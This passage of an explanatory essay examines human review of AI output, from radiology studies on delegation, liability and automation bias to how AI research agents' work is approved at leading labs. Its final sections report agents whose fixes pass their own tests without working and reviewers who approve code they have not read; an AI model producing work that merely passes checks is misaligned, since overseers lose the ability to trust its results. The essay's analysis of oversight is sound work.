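Chen and colleagues call the first result complementarity and report that the difference from the AI is statistically significant (p = 0.046). But the difference is three patients. Their test repeatedly drew samples of 400 from a set of 75 scans, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The advantage also disappeared in the second study, so the evidence that a group of assisted radiologists beats this AI is weak.

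Voting might work better when radiologists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, because voting cancels out errors only if people make different ones. Eight people who start from the same AI answer are likely to share some of its mistakes. But the different scans could equally explain the result. Either way, eight radiologists spending two minutes each on a scan is a lot of time for a gain of a few percentage points.

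### Showing similar cases

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes wrong answers look different from right ones. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's diagnosis, doesn't necessarily do this, because it can highlight the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested an alternative. They showed the patient's X-ray beside four others that physicians had confirmed as examples of the AI's suggested diagnosis. If the AI suggests an enlarged heart, the reader can compare the patient's heart with four enlarged ones and may see a mismatch when the suggestion is wrong.

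They recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Three X-rays came with no AI help, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a heat map, and three with the diagnosis and similar cases. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on two thirds of them. The last column below combines the published results in that proportion.

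| Help given | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and similar cases | 69% | 27% | 55% |

All three forms of AI help made physicians more accurate when the AI was right, and none made them noticeably less accurate when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest with similar cases, but only five points higher than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and each figure has a standard error of six or seven points. The paper's headline accuracy of 70% for similar cases applies only to X-rays that the AI read correctly. Overall, physicians with any of the three aids were less accurate than the AI, which scored 67%.

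The results in the middle column also don't establish that similar cases help people resist bad advice, which is what a reviewer most needs. Physicians without AI were right on only 24% of the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. With 14 options, a physician could also switch from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing the accuracy.

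When the AI was right, the radiologists were about 65% accurate if shown similar cases, 60% if shown only the diagnosis and 50% if shown a heat map. Solomon and colleagues conclude that heat maps harm experts' performance, but each figure comes from about 50 answers, so even the 15-point gap could be chance. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no detectable difference on average.

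### Building an AI that looks at something else

Reviewers who double-count evidence would do less harm if their evidence overlapped less with the AI's. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers behind this work suggests training AI to focus on information people are not already using. Reviewers would then be right to treat the AI's reading as independent. The aim would be to build the AI that is best for its users, which may not be the most accurate one.

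The model by Amin and colleagues gives an idea of the possible gain. The person already had two thirds of the clues used by the strongest AI in the model. Even with its help, the person's expected error was 0.449, compared with 0.400 for the AI alone. If a weaker AI, with a precision of 1.0 instead of 1.5, used only clues that the person lacked, the person's expected error with its help would be 0.333 by the same formula, lower than both.

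This assumes that somebody can find enough useful information that radiologists overlook. It also makes the system depend more on the person, since the weaker AI has an error of 0.500 on its own. A hospital that chose such an AI would give up most of the benefit of automating the easy cases.

The other suggestion in the interview is to train people to reason better about probabilities and to combine several pieces of information, which the interviewee calls a hard task.

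### A rule for dividing the cases

Delegation avoids the problem of combining the two opinions by using only one of them for most patients. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a hospital that sees the AI's probability for each patient and then chooses between AI alone, human alone and human with AI. For each option it calculates

m × V + C

and picks the option with the lowest total. V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses. The cost of one missed diagnosis in dollars is m, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time.

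To estimate V, the researchers compared how often each option led to a wrong treatment decision for patients with similar AI probabilities. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, in line with the radiologists' treatment choices. They set C at $10 whenever a radiologist reads the X-ray, roughly what they had paid per patient, and at zero when the AI decides alone.

Suppose that for patients with a certain AI probability, the three options have the values of V below. The figures are invented.

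| | V | Total if a miss costs $100 | Total if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.12 | $12 | $120 |
| Human alone | 0.09 | $19 | $100 |
| Human with AI | 0.10 | $20 | $110 |

If a miss costs $100, the hospital should let the AI decide, because the radiologist's time is worth more than the errors the radiologist would prevent. If a miss costs $1,000, the hospital should use the radiologist without the AI. The better choice changes at about $333, where preventing 0.03 missed diagnoses is worth $10.

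Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and AI. When a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the radiologists' share grows until it levels off at 51%. They should handle most of those cases without seeing the AI's output. The AI should decide the other 49% even when a miss is so expensive that the radiologist's time hardly matters, because the AI alone makes better decisions for those patients.

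This division reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided. Unaided radiologists' errors did as much harm as about 12 missed diagnoses per 100 patients.

The hospital would divide cases very differently if radiologists were perfect reasoners. A perfect reasoner never does worse with more information, so the hospital would never have a reason to hide the AI's output. When a miss costs $10,000, it would send 79% of cases to a radiologist with AI and leave the other 21% to the AI alone, because it would gain nothing by paying a radiologist to reach the same decision. The case for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining evidence, and would weaken if training or better tools could correct them.

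### Limits of the calculation

The researchers calculated this rule from readings they had already collected, and did not test how radiologists would respond to working under it. In the experiment, radiologists saw a mixture of easy and difficult X-rays. Under delegation they would see mainly the ones on which the AI was uncertain, and might change how carefully they read or how often they expected to find disease. Choosing the best of three estimates at every AI probability also tends to make a rule look slightly better than it would be on new patients.

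The rule applies to one condition at a time, which probably matters more in practice. If the AI is confident that a patient has no airspace opacity but unsure about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray and will see the lungs anyway, so the hospital saves little time. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach suits cases where the treating physician is clearly concerned about one condition.

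### A test on fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) designs a delegation rule from one experiment and tests it in another. In the first experiment, 1,501 members of the public each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, and could search the web.

The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that they were calibrated: of the statements given a probability of 0.8, 80% really were true. This makes the AI's accuracy easy to work out. Someone who answers "true" to every statement at 0.8 is right 80% of the time, and someone who answers "false" to every statement at 0.3 is right 70% of the time. Only people's own accuracy at each probability still has to be measured.

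| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

The figures for people come from a smooth curve fitted to their answers. The AI did better when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better in between. The best rule is therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and let people decide the rest.

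| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Human with AI | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, human alone decides the rest | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, human with AI decides the rest | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested the policies on new participants. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for every policy. Delegation performed best, and showing people the AI's probability on the cases they decided made no detectable difference. The AI was uncertain about those cases, so its probability gave people little information.

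The gain over the AI alone is real but less than two points. The published figures imply that people decided roughly a third of the statements without the AI's probability. They were right on about 64% of these, while the AI would have been right on about 59%. A five-point advantage on a third of the cases adds about 1.5 points overall.

The researchers trained software to combine each person's probability estimate with the AI's, and it was about as accurate as the best delegation rule. In this task, then, delegation provided nearly all the improvement that people could add to the AI's accuracy.

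This experiment also bears on whether feedback can correct a reviewer's mistakes. Participants received the correct answer after every statement, earned 35 cents for each one they got right, and worked with an AI whose probabilities were well calibrated. They still did worse than the AI whenever it was confident. Thirty statements may be too few to learn from, but the participants got more feedback than a radiologist is likely to get.

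Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that people gave about the right weight to the AI and too much to their own opinion. When participants declared a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. If the same applied to radiologists, showing them how often they are wrong when they feel sure would be more useful than persuading them to trust the AI. But the earlier analysis of radiologists found that they gave too little weight to the AI.

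People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. This is sensible if the AI is usually right, but it means a person asked to review cases where the AI is confident may not examine them closely.

### What happens as the AI improves

The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best rule would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

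For this estimate, they ran no new experiment and assumed that people's accuracy at a given AI probability would stay the same, whichever model produced it. That seems optimistic about people, because the statements that a better AI still rates as uncertain are probably harder for people too. If so, people would add even less. On the other hand, the statements came from Wikipedia, and a model may have been trained on the relevant facts or be able to look them up. A radiologist with a clinical history that the AI never receives may keep an advantage for longer.

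### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol draw on this evidence to propose that hospitals give AI and radiologists different parts of the work. They made the proposal in a 2025 editorial, which the Radiological Society of North America summarised in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In remarks quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they say they think that merging AI's and radiologists' work into a single process invites both automation neglect and automation bias.

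They describe three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases by itself, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. In screening, for example, the AI might clear normal images and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

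Only the third arrangement is delegation in the sense used here. In the first two, a radiologist still interprets every image, so the AI can't clear a patient by itself. These two also reduce double-counting, though this argument isn't in the editorial's summary. An AI that summarises the records gives the radiologist information from outside the image, and one that writes the report afterwards doesn't influence the diagnosis. But both produce new text that needs checking, because a summary can omit an important symptom and a report can misstate the radiologist's conclusion.

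Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix the arrangements. A trauma centre might have the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the doctor go first when teaching residents. They offer no new data, and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also want a form of clinical certification for AI systems, perhaps from independent bodies, because they think judging how a tool works in a real hospital goes beyond the FDA's traditional role.

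That would be a large change from existing practice. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than operate autonomously. A separate problem is who is responsible for a reading that nobody signed.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

The most serious objection to delegation is that no one reviews the cases where the AI is confident, and it will be wrong in some of them. A radiologist who reads only the uncertain cases will never see a tumour in a scan that the AI confidently marked as clear.

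In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans, the AI cleared 917 patients, five of whom had the disease. Suppose two of the 20 errors it shares with the radiologist are missed cases of the disease. If the radiologist also read the 917 cleared scans, without seeing the AI's output, they would find the other three diseased patients but raise 39 false alarms among the healthy ones.

At $10 per reading, this costs $9,170, or about $3,060 for each case of disease found. Even if the radiologist's time were free, the extra review would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only twice as bad, as in the delegation rule above, the review does more harm than good. For an aggressive cancer that doctors could have treated, a miss may well be 13 times as bad, and then the objection succeeds. Because the harm of a miss varies by condition, a hospital can't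 settle this for all conditions at once.

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors in confident cases than this example assumes. The radiologist in the example reads the scans unaided, but someone who signs off an AI's result has usually seen it. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, when readers could see the AI's output, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. If that is typical, delegation removes less protection than the example suggests, and a hospital that wants a real check on cleared scans should hide the AI's output from the reviewer.

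A cheaper safeguard is to have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. The hospital would learn only slowly whether the AI's errors were becoming more common, because a radiologist who read 100 of these scans a month would find a missed disease about once every three months.

Delegation also needs better evidence than the AI's own confidence. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that turn several parties' probabilities into a single decision. It proves that, without further assumptions about how their predictions are related, no such rule is reliable unless it in effect always follows the same party. A party's probability being very close to 0 or 1 is not enough to justify letting that party decide. Delegation is still possible, because a hospital can measure how accurate the AI and its radiologists are on its own patients, but a rule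 that worked in one hospital may fail in another.

The measurements can also go out of date. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that the designer of a delegation rule can recalibrate the AI as the cases change, provided they change slowly. But a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease could suddenly make the AI confidently wrong, before enough errors showed up in a sample. A hospital can prepare for known changes, for instance by sending every scan from a new machine to a radiologist until it has tested the AI on them. To catch unexpected changes, it would depend on somebody noticing that patients the AI had cleared were coming back ill.

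## What does a signature do besides catch errors?

A hospital could have reasons to keep the radiologist's signature even if the radiologist's review never made a reading more accurate. The signature identifies someone who is accountable for harm and gives the patient a person to question. It may also make the signer more careful, and it leaves someone with the power to stop a bad result or a failing system. Only some of these purposes require a signer who is as good as the system.

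### Someone to answer for harm

Compensating a patient takes money or insurance, not diagnostic skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists company accounts among the areas where regulations already certify people or their knowledge. In the United States, a chief executive has to certify accounts that other people prepared. The executive may be a worse accountant than those people, but can hire, question and replace them. So the person who answers for harm needs control over how the work is done more than skill at doing it.

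In radiology, the person held responsible is usually the radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* says that radiologists answer for their interpretations whether or not they relied on AI, and that liability generally depends on whether they met the standard of care. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI causes harm, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

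A hospital could also do this job, perhaps better. It chose the software, it can buy insurance, and it sees enough patients to measure how often the AI is wrong.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how the public assigns blame, led by Brown researcher Michael Bernstein and published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. These are the results for the brain bleed case.

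| What participants read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and its negative results have a stated error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. Support for the radiologist fell by almost 19 percentage points when an AI found the bleed and rose by about six when an AI missed it, though that rise could be chance.

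It can be reasonable to blame someone more for missing what an alert pointed to, because the alert made the mistake easier to avoid. But jurors know the alert was right, and the radiologist didn't know that at the time. In the invented example of 1,000 chest scans, 38 of the AI's 83 flags are false alarms. Bernstein suspects that people imagine AI gets everything right, and participants were more lenient when they knew its error rates.

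The same group later found that the order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI alert for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% if they had also read it before the alert. Reading twice therefore looks like good legal protection, but it may not help patients. In the prostate study by Chen and colleagues, it took longer without making radiologists noticeably more accurate.

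Courts that rely on medical experts instead of juries may lean the same way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected that advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The published averages can be grouped by the dose the patient received.

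| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. The differences were all under one point, and every average rating was on the favourable side of the scale. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts and give their opinions great weight.

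All three studies used short written cases, without lawyers, opposing experts or jury deliberation. Most real malpractice claims end in a private settlement, so there is little other evidence.

### The safest thing to sign

If radiologists expect to be judged like this, they have a reason to accept every AI flag, whatever they see in the image. Dismissing a correct flag risks a harsh verdict, while accepting a false one sends the patient for another scan, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. When the AI clears a scan, agreeing with it carries no extra penalty, and ordering a follow-up anyway is even safer for the radiologist.

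A very cautious radiologist would therefore order a follow-up whenever either reader suspects disease. In the example of 1,000 chest scans, this finds three more diseased patients and raises 39 more false alarms, the same result as having the radiologist reread every scan the AI cleared. That trade may be worth making for an aggressive cancer, but fear of a lawsuit pushes radiologists towards it for milder conditions too.

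A smaller push can also change decisions. If fear of a lawsuit doubles the weight that a typical radiologist gives to a miss on scans the AI has flagged, the radiologist's threshold for follow-up on those scans falls from one third to one fifth. A patient with a 0.25 probability of disease then gets another scan, even though the evidence about the patient hasn't changed.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, looked for this effect in five radiologists, who read the same 90 chest X-rays several times and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers had made up the AI's results, which were wrong for 12 patients. They told the radiologists in one session that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not be saved.

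| | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up (8 healthy patients the AI flagged) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer (4 patients the AI cleared) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Most of the harm came from the wrong results themselves. Keeping a record added 5.5 percentage points of needless follow-up (p = 0.03), or about two decisions out of 40, and its effect on missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The study is too small to show how much a record matters, and it may understate the effect because nobody could sue over these readings.

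Grayson Baird, a co-author of the jury studies, says in the Penn State article that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are now too severe for radiologists. He adds that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, which everyone pays for.

### Does accountability make people check?

A signature is supposed to make people work more carefully because their name is on the result. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job candidates, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's decision, often to an employer or a court. People who share a task with an automated system may feel less responsible for it, as they do when they share one with colleagues.

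The classic evidence comes from two aviation experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Participants in both used automated aids to perform simulated flight tasks. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they less often wrongly followed it or missed problems it hadn't reported.

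This doesn't show that requiring a signature would have the same effect. People who feel accountable may simply be more careful, and an organisation can't require that feeling. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues report that their attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. They found the link with checking only when they looked afterwards at which pilots had felt accountable.

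Signers may also feel less responsible than others think they are. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a laboratory study in which people using an automated aid assigned more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. A signer who feels the system made the decision may be surprised by how much responsibility a jury assigns to them.

Of the four jobs, this one depends most on the reviewer's competence. They can be less accurate than the system overall, but extra care improves the result only if their overrides meet the override condition.

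### Someone to question and someone to stop it

A patient who learns that a tumour was missed may want to ask why. A radiologist who read the image can say what they saw, but one who accepted the AI's answer can say only why they trusted it, for example because it had been right on similar scans. The patient can't tell from the signature which of these happened, or how readily the signer disagrees with the AI. In the lung-scan records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors studied, that readiness varied widely between radiologists, and women were six percentage points less likely than men to reject a positive finding.

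Questions can also lead to corrections. A patient may mention a symptom or an old operation that never reached the system, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Whoever hears this has to understand why it matters and be able to reopen the case, but doesn't have to read scans better than the AI. EU data protection law provides for this job separately, giving people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome for some decisions that software makes alone. The person they reach doesn't need to have signed anything beforehand, and in radiology would often be the treating physician.

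Stopping a system takes authority and a sign of trouble. A manager who notices that cleared patients are coming back ill can switch the AI off without being able to read an X-ray. Knowing when stopping helps is harder. If the radiologist in the example took over all 1,000 scans, errors would rise from 43 to 67. If all errors count equally, switching the AI off helps only if its errors have risen above 67. The weaker the replacement, the worse the AI has to get before anyone should stop it. Holding back a single result while somebody investigates usually does less harm than switching the AI off.

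### Blame without control

The person who signs may have too little control to deserve the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage. She argues that people can wrongly assign responsibility to somebody who had limited control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame.

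Prominent accidents can show that this happens but not how often. Surveys of the public suggest that it isn't rare. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people considered a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. The reverse was true of the other parties who could be liable, so adding a supervisor seems to draw blame away from everybody else. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people similarly blamed drivers who could not reasonably have avoided a crash.

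How much control does a reviewer really have? Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a measure:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is H(X|Y) divided by H(X), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the reviewer's decision and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's output. A reviewer who always accepts the output scores 0, and one who ignores it scores 1. If a system flags half of all cases, a reviewer who overrides 1% of flags and 1% of clearances scores 0.08, and one who overrides 10% of each scores 0.47.

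The measure captures both good and bad influence, so a reviewer who overrides one case in ten at random also scores 0.47. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that the measure predicted people's behaviour well, except that people who were poor at a task and had a much better system to help them relied on the system too little, much as the radiologists did. Douer and Meyer conclude that when the system is far more capable than the person, the person's share in the outcome will be small, even if they formally have a major role.

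Elish's argument fits some reviewers better than others. A radiologist who has the image, enough time and real freedom to disagree has control over the reading. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of results an hour, or whose employer penalises delays, has much less control, although both signatures look the same.

### What the rules require

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends the criticism from individual signers to public policy. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people can't do what most of these policies expect. In his view, the policies do harm because they make a faulty or controversial system look acceptable without correcting it, and let the agencies and companies behind it avoid responsibility. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the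 algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

The radiology evidence supports his doubt that review reliably corrects errors. An oversight rule may still be useful because it gives someone the power to stop the system or the right to question its decisions. But a government that defends a rule on those grounds shouldn't also claim that the rule makes decisions more accurate.

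The EU's AI Act requires less than Green proposes. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include AI for selecting job candidates. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers have to understand.

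Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias but not automation neglect. A reviewer who already overrides too many correct answers might take the warning as a reason to override more. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

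In the United States, Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the radiologist or other practitioner who performs a radiology service to sign the report of their interpretation. The rule presupposes a human interpreter. The FDA decides separately, device by device, what software may do without a clinician. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

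If no doctor reviews a result, someone else has to answer for errors. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for misdiagnoses that come directly from their systems, and should carry insurance for it. The policy is not law, but it would give an injured patient someone to claim against without requiring a doctor to sign a reading they did not make.

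## How is the work of AI research agents approved today?

At the companies that build the leading AI models, people still direct research agents and approve their work, but some reviewers no longer read it. The agents may be more skilled than their reviewers at a few well-defined tasks. More often, a reviewer could judge the work but has too much of it to read.

The evidence on research agents is much weaker than the evidence in radiology, where Agarwal and colleagues scored an AI and 227 radiologists on the same patients. Most of it comes from the companies that build the agents, from interviews, and from records of how people review code.

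### Anthropic's automation scale

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the measure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The last column below gives the shares for August 2026. The lower two are derived from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

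| Level | Who does the work | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | The AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself | None |
| AL4, "leads" | The AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | The AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | The AI does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

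In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

The definition of "leads" includes human sign-off. Bodkin and colleagues quote the full wording, in which the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", and point out that none of this requires the human to understand the output. A researcher who has only glanced at the final graph counts as having approved the work, just as one who has read every line of code does. The 26% therefore measures how much Claude does without measuring how well anyone checks it.

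Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. These records are probably better evidence of who ran an experiment than of who thought of it, since people often discuss ideas aloud. But a consistent bias would affect both the February and the August figures, so the steep rise between them is more trustworthy than either exact figure. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same measure from their own data and have a third party validate it.

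METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the outside. It found that human researchers remain in control and that AI speeds them up mainly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

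Other people can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says publishing the details would help other companies speed up too.

### How often OpenAI's agents need help

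OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

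In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Polish outlet Spider's Web reported this figure from the announcement in *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026).

A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own.

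| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figure is a share of successful tasks, while the table's figures are shares of all tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of four to eight hours, finish 35 alone, finish 45 with human help and fail at 20. Their success rate without help is 35%, and 45 of the 80 successful tasks, or 56%, needed help.

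Agents succeeded by themselves 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% for code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks are now harder, the agents have improved more than the table shows.

Readers can learn little about the quality of review from these figures. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention could come from someone who understood the code or from someone who only saw that it had failed. A researcher might spot a flaw in an experiment's design, or might just tell the agent to try again after a crash.

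The absence of an intervention also does not prove that the work was right. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. If interventions become rarer, the agents may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be noticing fewer of them. The falling rejection rate in the lung-scan records was ambiguous in the same way.

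### Approving code without reading it

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers did much of their supervising before there was anything to approve, by configuring the agent in advance, planning the task with it and watching it work. They also reviewed the result afterwards.

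Developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

Tests are a reasonable shortcut, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a dataset, and the test checks only that no duplicates remain. The agent would pass even if it had also deleted thousands of valid records. If the agent also wrote the test, the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which software fixes written by agents passed their tests but didn't work properly.

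Most of the 17 developers were not AI researchers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers who ran the study. The interviews show what some heavy users do, but not how common it is. The developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, so Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to have more trouble.

Some researchers at the leading AI companies describe even less human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He added that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of research driven by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, said there was no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's leading model, read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations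 earlier.

An Anthropic employee similarly described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, published an outline of the stages by which organisations adopt AI. In July 2026 he placed Anthropic at a stage where the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions.

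These are individual remarks, and people may exaggerate how much their work has changed. They do show that some researchers accept code they haven't read, at companies where a human approves the output.

This way of working could also make people worse reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The experiments involved people learning something new, so an expert might lose these skills more slowly. But a junior researcher who starts out supervising agents might never acquire them.

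### More work for each reviewer

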